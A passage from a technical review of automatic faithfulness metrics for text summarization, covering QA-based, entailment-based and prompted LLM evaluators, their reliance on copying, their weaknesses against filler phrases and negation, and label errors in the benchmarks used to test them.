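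A correlation also does not show how often a metric misjudges individual summaries, so *TRUE* (2022) evaluates 12 metrics by the chance that each scores a randomly chosen consistent text above an inconsistent one. Its 11 datasets cover summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking. Large NLI models and QA-based metrics both did well, and combining them did better still. Fabbri and colleagues had found the same with summaries, where a combination of QAFactEval and SummaC, adjusted using human labels, averaged 79.5%.

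Combining the two families of metrics helps because they miss different errors. In FRANK, QAGS was most sensitive to errors within a statement, such as the wrong person or action. Neither QAGS nor FEQA detected errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun with the wrong antecedent. DAE detected these better than any other metric.

### Cost

QA-based metrics were slow because they run a question generator and an answering model many times for each summary. Laban and colleagues timed several metrics on the same graphics processor, using articles that averaged 33 sentences:

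| Metric | Documents per minute |
|---|---|
| QuestEval | 22.7 |
| FEQA | 33.9 |
| SummaC, convolutional version | 433 |
| DAE | 755 |
| FactCC | 13,900 |

At these speeds, checking 100,000 summaries would take about three days with QuestEval and about four hours with SummaC. This matters for filtering a training set or scoring summaries during training. Some of QuestEval's computing time was avoidable. Scialom and colleagues found that keeping 20 versions of each question instead of one raised its average correlation only from 0.344 to 0.356.

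### Finding the error

QA-based metrics needed extra computation, but they also seemed to explain their scores. With SummaC, at least in the simpler version, a reader can trace a low score to a sentence that lacks support, but not to the faulty word. A QA-based metric produces a question and two conflicting answers, which anyone can read. Wang and colleagues presented this as a strength of QAGS, and other researchers used such metrics to locate and correct errors.

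The explanations were less trustworthy than they looked. One faithful summary said that archaeologists had used DNA samples to find out whether ancient Egyptians had domesticated ibises. For the question "What are archeologists using to determine whether the birds were domesticated?", QAGS found "DNA samples" in both the article and the summary. For a nearly identical question, it found "hatchery structures" in the article, so a reader who saw only that question would wrongly suspect an error in the summary.

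Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested this systematically in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, using summaries in which annotators had marked the unsupported words. They checked whether QuestEval and QAFactEval gave low scores to the right phrases. Both metrics did worse than a simple method that marks a word as unsupported if it does not occur in the article. This held on all three sets of summaries, including some where the QA-based metrics were better at judging whole summaries.

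The main cause was invented content in the questions. In one example, the article supports the summary's claim that someone collects "matchbox labels", but the summary adds "for the past 15 years", which is not in the article. To test "matchbox labels", the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't answer this, so the metric marks the correct phrase as an error.

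For unfaithful XSum summaries in the CLIFF dataset, 93% of QAFactEval's questions and 45% of QuestEval's contained material absent from the article. On CLIFF's CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval correctly accepted 93% of supported phrases when the question contained no such material, but only 65% when it did.

The same fault does little harm to the score for the whole summary. Only an unfaithful summary can introduce invented content into a question, and an unanswerable question lowers that summary's score, as it should. A metric can therefore score the summary correctly while marking the wrong words as unfaithful. The outcome is worse if the model answers the faulty question anyway and its answer happens to match the summary, as in the examples from Maynez and colleagues.

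Shorter questions contain fewer errors but can be ambiguous. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the article also reports rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If the answering model picks those counties, the metric rejects a correct place name. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 short, medium and long questions for 150 summaries, and all three lengths located errors about as poorly as QAFactEval's own questions. Choosing the best question for each phrase helped, but this required already knowing where the errors were.

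Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers of future metrics should favor entailment. A question long enough to be unambiguous repeats most of the summary sentence, so checking whether the document answers it comes close to checking whether the document implies the sentence. Two of the three researchers had developed DAE, a competing entailment-based metric, but the results with human-written questions support their argument regardless of how well DAE performed. Simple word matching is not a substitute, because it cannot detect an intrinsic error made entirely of words from the article.

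## Did the metrics detect unfaithfulness or features that accompany it?

A faithfulness metric can agree with annotators without checking any of a summary's claims. On CNN/DailyMail, summaries that copy whole sentences are nearly always faithful, so a program that measures only copying will score many faithful summaries correctly. The agreement breaks down once summarizers can reword without making errors, because the program gives these faithful summaries low scores. In 2020, researchers began testing whether published metrics had this weakness.

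### Five conditions for a valid metric

Researchers usually judged a metric by its correlation with human scores. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, made this only one of five conditions:

- Boundedness: a summary's score falls between the score of a random summary from the dataset and that of the reference summary.
- Sensitivity: the score falls as errors increase.
- Robustness: the metric responds to all the common types of error.
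- Generality: the other conditions hold for different kinds of text.
- Human correlation: the score agrees with human judgments of factuality.

To test sensitivity, they planted one, two or three errors in reference summaries, using 500 from each of three datasets. Two were XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and the other was SAMSum, a set of conversations written by linguists. Some errors altered an entity, such as a name, and others altered a different part of the sentence. The table shows average scores on XSum for FEQA and for a version of ROUGE-1 that compares the summary with the article:

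| Planted errors | ROUGE-1, entity errors | ROUGE-1, other errors | FEQA, entity errors | FEQA, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.61 | 10.61 | 27.87 | 27.87 |
| 1 | 10.49 | 10.76 | 23.20 | 26.94 |
| 2 | 10.40 | 10.86 | 20.05 | 26.55 |
| 3 | 10.33 | 10.92 | 15.81 | 26.06 |

ROUGE-1 rose with each added non-entity error, so less faithful summaries scored higher. FEQA always fell, but three entity errors lowered it by 12 points, while three non-entity errors lowered it by less than 2.

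FEQA also failed on real summaries. Gabriel and colleagues marked the errors in 250 XSum summaries and 250 SAMSum summaries written by T5 models. A good metric's scores should correlate clearly and negatively with errors, but FEQA's correlations were 0.04 and -0.03. BERTScore, which uses BERT to compare the meanings of words, had the strongest correlation on XSum, at only -0.17.

### Metrics that tracked copying

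*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) defined the problem more precisely. It calls a feature a spurious correlate if it correlates with human judgments in the data used to evaluate a metric, but not in a carefully constructed test set. For example, if every reply in a dialogue test were either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker would appear to be an excellent measure of conversation quality.

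For summaries, they examined density, the average length of the passages copied from the article. Density can't separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. They used SummEval's human ratings of 16 systems on CNN/DailyMail:

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density by itself matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

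Some correlation with density is legitimate, because the summaries that copied more were more faithful. But density's correlation with the human ratings was only about 0.4, so a metric that reproduced those ratings perfectly would also correlate with density at about 0.4. DAE's correlation with density was nearly twice that. Inconsistent human ratings could explain part of the difference.

Durmus and colleagues then tested how often each metric identified the more faithful of two systems. They repeated the test with only the systems that copied relatively little and had an average faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5, a group that included the best abstractive systems of the time.

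| Metric | Correct, all pairs of systems | Correct, faithful abstractive systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC rebuilt on a newer network | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the published metrics did worse than guessing on the systems that mattered most. The exact percentages are uncertain because the group contains only some of the 16 systems.

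The last row shows that the problem could be reduced. While the network learned to recognize unfaithful summaries, a second component learned to predict density from the network's internal representation of the text, and training pushed the network to make that prediction harder. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28, and its accuracy on the faithful abstractive systems more than doubled. Both versions learned from FactCC's artificial examples, so better training data can't explain the gain.

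Two metrics for chatbot replies had a similar problem, correlating more strongly with other features than with human ratings. On one set of conversations, USL-H had a correlation of 0.32 with the ratings and 0.36 with the length of the reply. MAUDE had a correlation of 0.14 with the ratings and 0.24 with perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Neither length nor perplexity depends on the rest of the conversation.

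### Older and newer summarizers

If metrics rely on features of the summaries they were developed on, their accuracy should change as summarizers change. Tang and colleagues tested this with AggreFact, which they built by merging nine annotated datasets. They grouped the summaries by whether they came from older systems such as the pointer-generator, early Transformers such as BertSum, or the strongest fine-tuned models, BART, PEGASUS and T5.

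The table shows balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail. The last column is an average weighted by the number of test summaries in each group.

| Metric | Older systems (2,166 summaries) | Early Transformers (375) | Strongest fine-tuned models (559) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% | 75.6% |
| SummaC, convolutional version | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
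| SummaC, simpler version | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a verdict | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 71.7% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% | 67.6% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 64.8% |

Older systems wrote 70% of the test summaries, and their errors, such as repetition, were easier to detect. A pooled score therefore mostly measures how well a metric detects errors that newer summarizers no longer made. QAFactEval beats QuestEval by 11 points on the weighted average but scores two points lower on the newest summaries.

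The ranking of the metrics on the newest summaries is less certain than the overall decline. Tang and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each metric, dataset and group of summarizers, and some cut-offs were based on very few unfaithful summaries, such as BART's in PolyTope. When they used a single cut-off for all the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAFactEval rose to 67.8%, while the convolutional version of SummaC fell from first place to 61.0%. QuestEval led with 70.2%, but its lead over the other specialized metrics was not statistically significant.

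XSum shows no such decline. QAFactEval scored 60.5% on the older systems and 65.9% on the strongest fine-tuned models, while the convolutional version of SummaC scored 67.5% and 67.0%, respectively. This is possibly because XSum summaries from every period reword heavily, so copying never helped the metrics much.

The cut-offs also suggest that scores depend on how much a summary rewords its source. For every metric, the average cut-off was lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the metrics giving lower scores to XSum's more abstractive summaries, even faithful ones. A single cut-off for both kinds of summary will therefore tend to reject faithful rewording or accept errors in copied text.

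A metric that could detect one type of error on CNN/DailyMail did not necessarily detect it on XSum. Among summaries whose only error was an invented noun phrase, QAFactEval flagged 79% on CNN/DailyMail and 55% on XSum. The simpler version of SummaC flagged 82% and 49%.

### GPT-3 and the factuality metrics

Summaries changed much more with the move to instruction-tuned models than they had from one fine-tuned model to the next. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with BRIO and T0. BRIO was a fine-tuned summarizer with the best reported results on both standard news datasets. T0 was trained to follow prompts for many tasks, including summarizing articles from those datasets.

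They collected 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles from March to June 2022, which made it unlikely that the models had seen them in training. GPT-3 received the article and a request to summarize it in three sentences for CNN or one for the BBC. Three crowd workers per article then chose the best and worst of the three summaries, with ties allowed. The table shows how often a majority chose each system:

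| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | BBC: best | BBC: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-3 won clearly, but all three workers chose it as best on fewer than 30% of the articles. Workers who rejected BRIO's BBC summaries often mentioned misleading or incorrect information.

Goyal and colleagues also ran the automatic metrics on 500 articles from each of four older test sets. The table shows average scores for two of those sets. Each metric has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

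| Metric | CNN: PEGASUS | CNN: BRIO | CNN: GPT-3 | XSum: PEGASUS | XSum: BRIO | XSum: GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| QAFactEval | 4.41 | 3.83 | 3.64 | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.95 |
| FactCC | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| DAE | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| SummaC | 0.11 | -0.05 | -0.07 | -0.30 | -0.33 | -0.26 |

On CNN, every metric except FactCC scored GPT-3 below both fine-tuned systems, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found a factual error when they read its summaries. Results were more mixed on Daily Mail and Newsroom, but QAFactEval and DAE ranked GPT-3 last on both. On XSum, every metric except QuestEval ranked it first.

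GPT-3 tended to score lower than BRIO where it reworded more and higher where it reworded less. In the summaries that people judged, 41% of GPT-3's two-word sequences on CNN were absent from the article, compared with 36% of BRIO's. On the BBC articles, the figures were 42% for GPT-3 and 61% for BRIO. Real errors probably also lowered BRIO's XSum scores, so the CNN results are the better evidence against the metrics.

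The study is significantly limited because the workers gave overall preferences and did not label faithfulness. They had instructions to check the facts and mark down incorrect summaries, but could still prefer a clear summary with a small error. They also judged different articles from those used to test the metrics.

The 2023 news benchmark by Zhang and colleagues fills part of this gap. Its annotators judged faithfulness directly and rated PEGASUS and an instruction-tuned GPT-3 almost the same on CNN/DailyMail. DAE scored PEGASUS 0.15 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that doesn't appear in the annotators' ratings.

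### Corrections, harmless edits and empty sentences

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024; revised November 2025) tested six metrics more directly: QuestEval, SummaC, three later specialized models (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck) and GPT-4o-mini as a prompted evaluator.

They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features, such as the word pairs and names shared by the source and summary, and the ratio of source length to summary length. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confident and correct, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium otherwise. Every metric did best on the easy summaries and much worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC lost the most accuracy, while UniEval, MiniCheck and the prompted evaluator lost less.

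The hard group probably also contains summaries with wrong labels. If annotators mistakenly marked a heavily copied summary as unfaithful, the classifier would confidently predict the opposite label, and a metric that correctly rated the summary faithful would lose points. The decline therefore somewhat overstates the metrics' weakness.

The next test avoids much of this problem by changing one summary at a time. Ramprasad and Wallace used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. They also had a language model make harmless changes to the uncorrected summaries, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering the sentences. A good metric's score should rise after the correction and stay the same after the harmless changes.

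QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. Scores from SummaC, which averages its sentence scores, and from the three specialized models often rose at least as much when the language model added an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the error in place as they did after a correction. MiniCheck and UniEval also gave lower scores when a rewrite used "not" without changing the meaning. Only the prompted evaluator's scores rose consistently after corrections and changed little after the other edits.

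Ramprasad and Wallace then tried sentences with no content at all. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". They tested that fragment, as well as a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. The table shows examples that they selected to illustrate the effect:

| Metric | Original claim | Empty phrase alone | Claim followed by the phrase |
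|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Adding "The document discusses" to the claim that water has "structural memory" raised its MiniCheck score almost a hundredfold. For UniEval and MiniCheck, the new score is the average of the two separate scores. SummaC and AlignScore scores rose more than averaging can explain.

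Adding a phrase raised these four metrics' scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as a real correction did. The gain was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and small ones such as Llama 7B. One objection is that ordinary summaries do not contain such phrases. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these metrics as suitable for any summary. The weakness would matter most to a developer who trains a summarizer to maximize one of these scores, since the summarizer could learn to add filler.

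Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the harmless edits on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. The scores from all six metrics shifted to some degree, and rewrites with negation caused the most consistent problems. MiniCheck was among the most stable, but negation still affected its scores, especially on the court judgments. No human annotators checked that the edits preserved meaning, so some of the changes in score may have been justified.

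### A prompted evaluator's own weakness

The empty phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini, but its scores sometimes reflected facts from its training rather than the content of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace had it score two summaries of each Wikipedia-based document, one that agreed with the text and one that did not. Some of the documents had been altered to support a false claim. The model scored the unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases when the document was unaltered, and in 3.1% when the document was false and the unsupported summary was true.

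Even with false documents, the evaluator ranked the two summaries correctly or tied them about 97% of the time. But their scores moved closer together, which could cause errors with a fixed cut-off. This matters most for fiction, contested claims and facts that have changed since the model's training.

Evaluators have a similar problem when they grade answers to questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes language models that often ignored the supplied reference answer when it contradicted their stored knowledge. Replacing it with an answer that matched that knowledge returned accuracy almost to normal. This shows that the evaluators could follow the grading instructions, so the conflict was the likely cause.

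### Faults in the metrics and faults in the benchmarks

The high scores for empty phrases come from faults in particular metrics, because the added words contain no information and leave the source and the claim unchanged. The trouble with negation and the prompted evaluator's reliance on parametric knowledge are also faults in the metrics. A better benchmark could expose these faults sooner but would not remove them.

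Both the metrics and the benchmarks contributed to the reliance on copying. Durmus and colleagues showed that a metric could depend on it less, but the benchmarks gave designers little reason to try, since a metric could do well on most of the CNN/DailyMail data by rewarding copied text. Goyal and colleagues add that the designers of QuestEval and QAFactEval chose their components by testing them on fine-tuned summarizers. Godbole and Jia (2025) report in *Verify with Caution* that newer evaluators still show some bias toward copied text.

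Two evaluators can also have the same balanced accuracy, the usual benchmark measure, while tending to make opposite kinds of errors. On one dataset of answers to expert questions, GPT-4-turbo recognized 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones. A specialized evaluator had nearly the reverse results, and so the same balanced accuracy. Although their benchmark scores are the same, a user who mainly wants to catch errors should prefer the specialized evaluator.

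Older metrics can still do well in comparisons with human judgments. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which covers 14 metrics and seven datasets, the convolutional version of SummaC had the highest rank correlation with human judgments of factual consistency on SummEval, at 0.65. SummEval's summaries come from fine-tuned and older systems, which favors SummaC. But SummaC also led on scientific papers, at 0.70, where one language-model evaluator had a correlation of -0.35. Resistance to empty phrases therefore does not guarantee accurate scores on long documents.

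Wrong labels can also change the ranking. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) reports that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels are wrong, based on a manual check of cases where GPT-4's answers differed from the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used several language models to find doubtful labels among 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, then reviewed 344 by hand. They judged 117 to be mislabeled and 159 ambiguous. In their sample of AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries, the number labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. After these changes, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth. Seo and colleagues reviewed only labels flagged using a language model, so they would have missed any mistakes that the models shared with the annotators.

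Some labels also follow a looser rule than the benchmarks assume. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge each sentence separately and compared the results with human labels for whole summaries. For all five models, the average of the sentence verdicts matched the human labels better than the strict rule did on two of the four benchmarks. On the other two, including AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries, the average matched better for three of the five models.

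In one of the benchmarks with the clearer pattern, all five models rejected at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labeled faithful. A manual check of some of these summaries found that 22 of 28 rejected sentences were unfaithful. Labels that miss such errors favor a metric that averages its sentence scores over one that rejects a summary for a single error. This may be one reason SummaC did better in its designers' tests with the average than with the lowest sentence score.

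## What do current evaluators keep from the older metrics?

Current evaluators still divide a summary into parts, compare each part with the document and combine the results. The biggest changes are in the size of the parts, the model that judges them and the examples that model learns from.

### Checking one claim at a time

In claim-by-claim checking, a language model first rewrites the summary as short claims, each stating a single fact. The evaluator then finds relevant passages in the document, or uses the whole document if it is short. Finally, an entailment model or a prompted evaluator judges whether this evidence supports each claim. Under the strict rule, the whole summary counts as unfaithful if one claim is unsupported.

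*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from a broadcast interview about flight delays. The summary says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert accepts the weather excuse but rejects the labor one.

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Some airlines say that weather is beyond their control | Yes |
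| Some airlines say that labor problems are beyond their control | Yes |
| Experts disagree about the weather | No |
| Experts disagree about labor problems | Yes |

SummaC would give the summary sentence a single score, based on how strongly individual interview sentences imply all of it. QAGS might generate the question "Who disagrees with the airlines?" and get matching answers from the summary and the interview, without testing what the disagreement is about. Checking each claim separately shows where the error is and avoids the badly worded questions that caused errors in the QA-based metrics.

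Under the strict rule, a checker's mistakes add up. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a faithful summary with ten claims passes only about 60% of the time. SummaC's average is less sensitive to one wrong verdict, but a real error may also barely lower it.

Splitting does not always help. When Tang, Laban and Durrett split single sentences into claims, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose only from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of the test doubled from $107 to $212. The convolutional version of SummaC lost 3.3 points. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, instead started from whole summaries. The table gives average balanced accuracy on four datasets, using the better of two whole-summary prompts for the last two evaluators:

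| Evaluator | Whole summary | Separate claims |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large version | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a small detector from the company Vectara | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| o3-mini, prompted | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 77.4% | 73.0% |

Splitting the summary into sentences helped the small detectors, in line with the earlier finding that entailment models work better on one summary sentence at a time. The larger models did worse with split summaries, but the prompts also differed, so splitting may not explain the whole drop.

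### MiniCheck's synthetic errors

MiniCheck, like FactCC, learns from artificial errors. FactCC's designers corrupted the summary sentence, and a classifier could often recognize the damage without reading the article. One of MiniCheck's two procedures leaves the claim alone and changes the document:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that imply it only when combined.
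3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows, the claim counts as unsupported.

In an invented example, "Okafor opened the shop in 2001" and "He sold it a year later" together imply that Okafor sold the shop in 2002. The same claim can be paired with one document that supports it and another that does not, so its wording is a much weaker clue to whether it is supported. The model also has to combine sentences, which is not possible with SummaC's sentence pairs.

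The other procedure starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence, and the researchers remove sentences from the text one at a time and check which facts the remaining text still supports. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, compared with FactCC's million. For the best version of MiniCheck, the researchers added 21,000 examples from Adversarial NLI.

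They tested it on ten datasets, four of which contain summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy and the cost of running the full test:

| Evaluator | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Interviews | Meetings | All ten datasets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, convolutional version | 65.2% | 54.5% | 63.7% | 62.8% | 62.1% | $0.85 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 51.1% | 61.5% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 67.9% | $0.85 |
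| QAFactEval | 54.3% | 62.1% | 61.3% | 65.7% | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| AlignScore | 52.4% | 71.4% | 69.2% | 72.6% | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | 69.9% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 77.3% | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 66.7% | 76.5% | 71.4% | 79.9% | 75.3% | $107 |

Each metric used a single preset cut-off instead of one tuned for each dataset. This is closer to real use and partly explains why the older metrics score lower here than in their designers' tests.

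The training data seems to account for most of MiniCheck's advantage. The same network trained on all of Adversarial NLI, without the synthetic examples, averaged 61.4%, 13 points below MiniCheck. But empty phrases still raised MiniCheck's scores, despite its better training examples.

### FaithBench and its hard cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on summaries by ten language models from eight families. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Most of the source passages were 100 to 400 words long, and some were designed to trick models, for example by mixing facts about two people in the same profession.

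To avoid spending annotators' time on obvious errors, the researchers first ran five detectors over the summaries: two entailment-style models (True-NLI and TrueTeacher), HHEM-2.1-Open, and prompted versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They kept 115 passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing passages with stray captions, advertisements and other problems, they had 66 passages and 660 summaries. A later version of the dataset has 75 passages.

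Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages in the summaries and gave each one a label:

- **Benign:** clearly unsupported, but backed by common knowledge or reasoning, so that a reader would accept it.
- **Questionable:** people may reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.
- **Unwanted:** a clear error that is not benign. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it, and extrinsic if it is neither supported nor true.

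This definition of "extrinsic" excludes true additions, which older typologies included. Each summary takes the most severe label given to any of its passages. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the clearest categories, consistent and unwanted. It was 0.68 when benign summaries counted as consistent, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third category. These figures come from after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

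The extra labels change how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted errors in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate. Counting benign and questionable passages as well raises its rate to 84% and drops it to a tie for seventh. Background knowledge that a reader might welcome accounts for part of the difference.

Bao and colleagues then tested the detectors, counting a summary as unfaithful if its label was unwanted or questionable:

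| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.3% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.7% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 55.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 54.2% |
| True-NLI | 50.6% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 44.9% |

Detectors with these near-chance scores may still be accurate on ordinary summaries. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on a set made up only of their disagreements must average 50%, even if both are right about 95% of all summaries. If five detectors split three to two, their average accuracy on that summary is either 40% or 60%.

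FaithBench's selection was less extreme, because the detectors could agree on up to three summaries per passage. The selection rule also doesn't fully explain the low scores, since MiniCheck was not used to choose the passages and still did badly. The summaries seem to be hard for detectors in general. Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o with one prompt reached 85.1% on RAGTruth, another set of summaries by language models, but 62.5% on FaithBench, even after they dropped the benign and questionable cases. Bao and colleagues say the ten models' error rates may also not hold for ordinary passages.

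### Giving the evaluator annotated examples

Earlier researchers used human labels to train detectors. FaithJudge, the method that Tamber and colleagues developed, puts them in the prompt instead. To judge one FaithBench summary, the evaluator sees the nine other summaries of the same passage, with the errors that people marked and their labels. The table compares its balanced accuracy with the best result each model achieved without these examples:

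| Model used as evaluator | Best without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The 15-point gain for o3-mini is large for such a hard set. With more examples in the prompt, the evaluator found many more of the errors, while the number of faithful summaries it wrongly flagged rose only slightly. Different models may make similar mistakes about the same passage, so the examples may show the evaluator what to look for.

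The evaluator did not learn from the examples how to recognize acceptable additions. When it could choose "benign" as a verdict, it labeled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries that way and called 51 consistent.

FaithJudge also needs human annotations for every passage, so it suits comparisons of new models on a fixed set of passages but cannot check a summary of a new document. Of the 45 pairs among FaithBench's ten models, FaithJudge ranked six in a different order from the annotators, while Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard ranked 16 differently.

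### Two older designs in 2026

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used an entailment-based metric much like the early ones. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small NLI model compared each summary sentence with the whole trial record. The average entailment probability was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.25 for Gemini.

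Taken literally, these scores would mean that most sentences lack support. A human annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six qualities and found unsupported claims to be the main problem, with an average score of 1.55. But the metric did not identify which summaries had them. Its correlation with the ratings for unsupported claims was -0.06, although its correlation with the six ratings combined was 0.30.

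Williams suggests that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score because it does not contradict the record. A working NLI model should label such a claim neutral and give it a low entailment score, so this would be a fault in the model, not in entailment as a test. Another possible cause is the long premise, as it was for some early NLI models. The study cannot separate these explanations because Williams did not test the metric on shorter parts of the record.

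The study's main result was that adding related research abstracts to the prompt raised the average entailment score by 0.0125, a statistically significant but tiny amount. Because that score does not track unsupported claims, the increase does not show that the abstracts reduced them.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, revive the idea of separating types of error. Their index scores a summary's named entities, its relations (who did what to whom) and its quantities. It then combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so that one low score pulls down the total. The quantity check accepts reasonable rounding and simple sums, which is useful for financial reports. For entities, the score is

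$$H=\frac{e^{a}+e^{b}}{e^{a}+e^{b}+e^{c}+e^{d}+e^{f}}$$

Here $a$ measures the overlap among the source, reference and summary, and $b$ measures the overlap between the reference and summary. The other terms lower the score. Of these, $c$ is the share of the summary's entities found in neither the source nor the reference, $d$ measures the overlap between the source and summary, and $f$ is meant to capture what the summary left out.

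The formula therefore rewards a name that appears in the reference but not in the source, which Katwe and colleagues call "positive hallucination". ROUGE has the same fault. A name that the source supports but the reference omits counts against the summary. Also, the published examples do not match the formula. All five terms lie between 0 and 1, so the score cannot exceed $2e/(2e+3)$, or 0.64, but the examples include entity scores of 0.92.

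Katwe and colleagues tested the index on SummEval's 16 older systems. It correlated at 0.66 with the average of four human ratings, most of which concern qualities other than consistency. Its correlation with the consistency rating alone was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for MiniCheck and 0.51 for the index's own relation score. For individual summaries, the index's correlation with consistency was 0.08, compared with 0.38 for MiniCheck.

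The earlier problems with error types apply here too. Katwe and colleagues take the low correlations among the three scores as evidence that they measure distinct errors, but three noisy scores would also correlate weakly. The index also penalizes omissions, so it mixes faithfulness with content selection, as PolyTope's labels did.

### Prompted evaluators in 2026

Newer prompted evaluators do well on the old benchmarks, and some of their apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from the QAGS study and SummEval. Each model agreed with the original labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two of the researchers then reviewed disagreements. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS and 55 of 63 from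 SummEval.

The reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. They reviewed only summaries on which the models and the original label disagreed, so any shared mistakes remain. All the summaries came from older systems.

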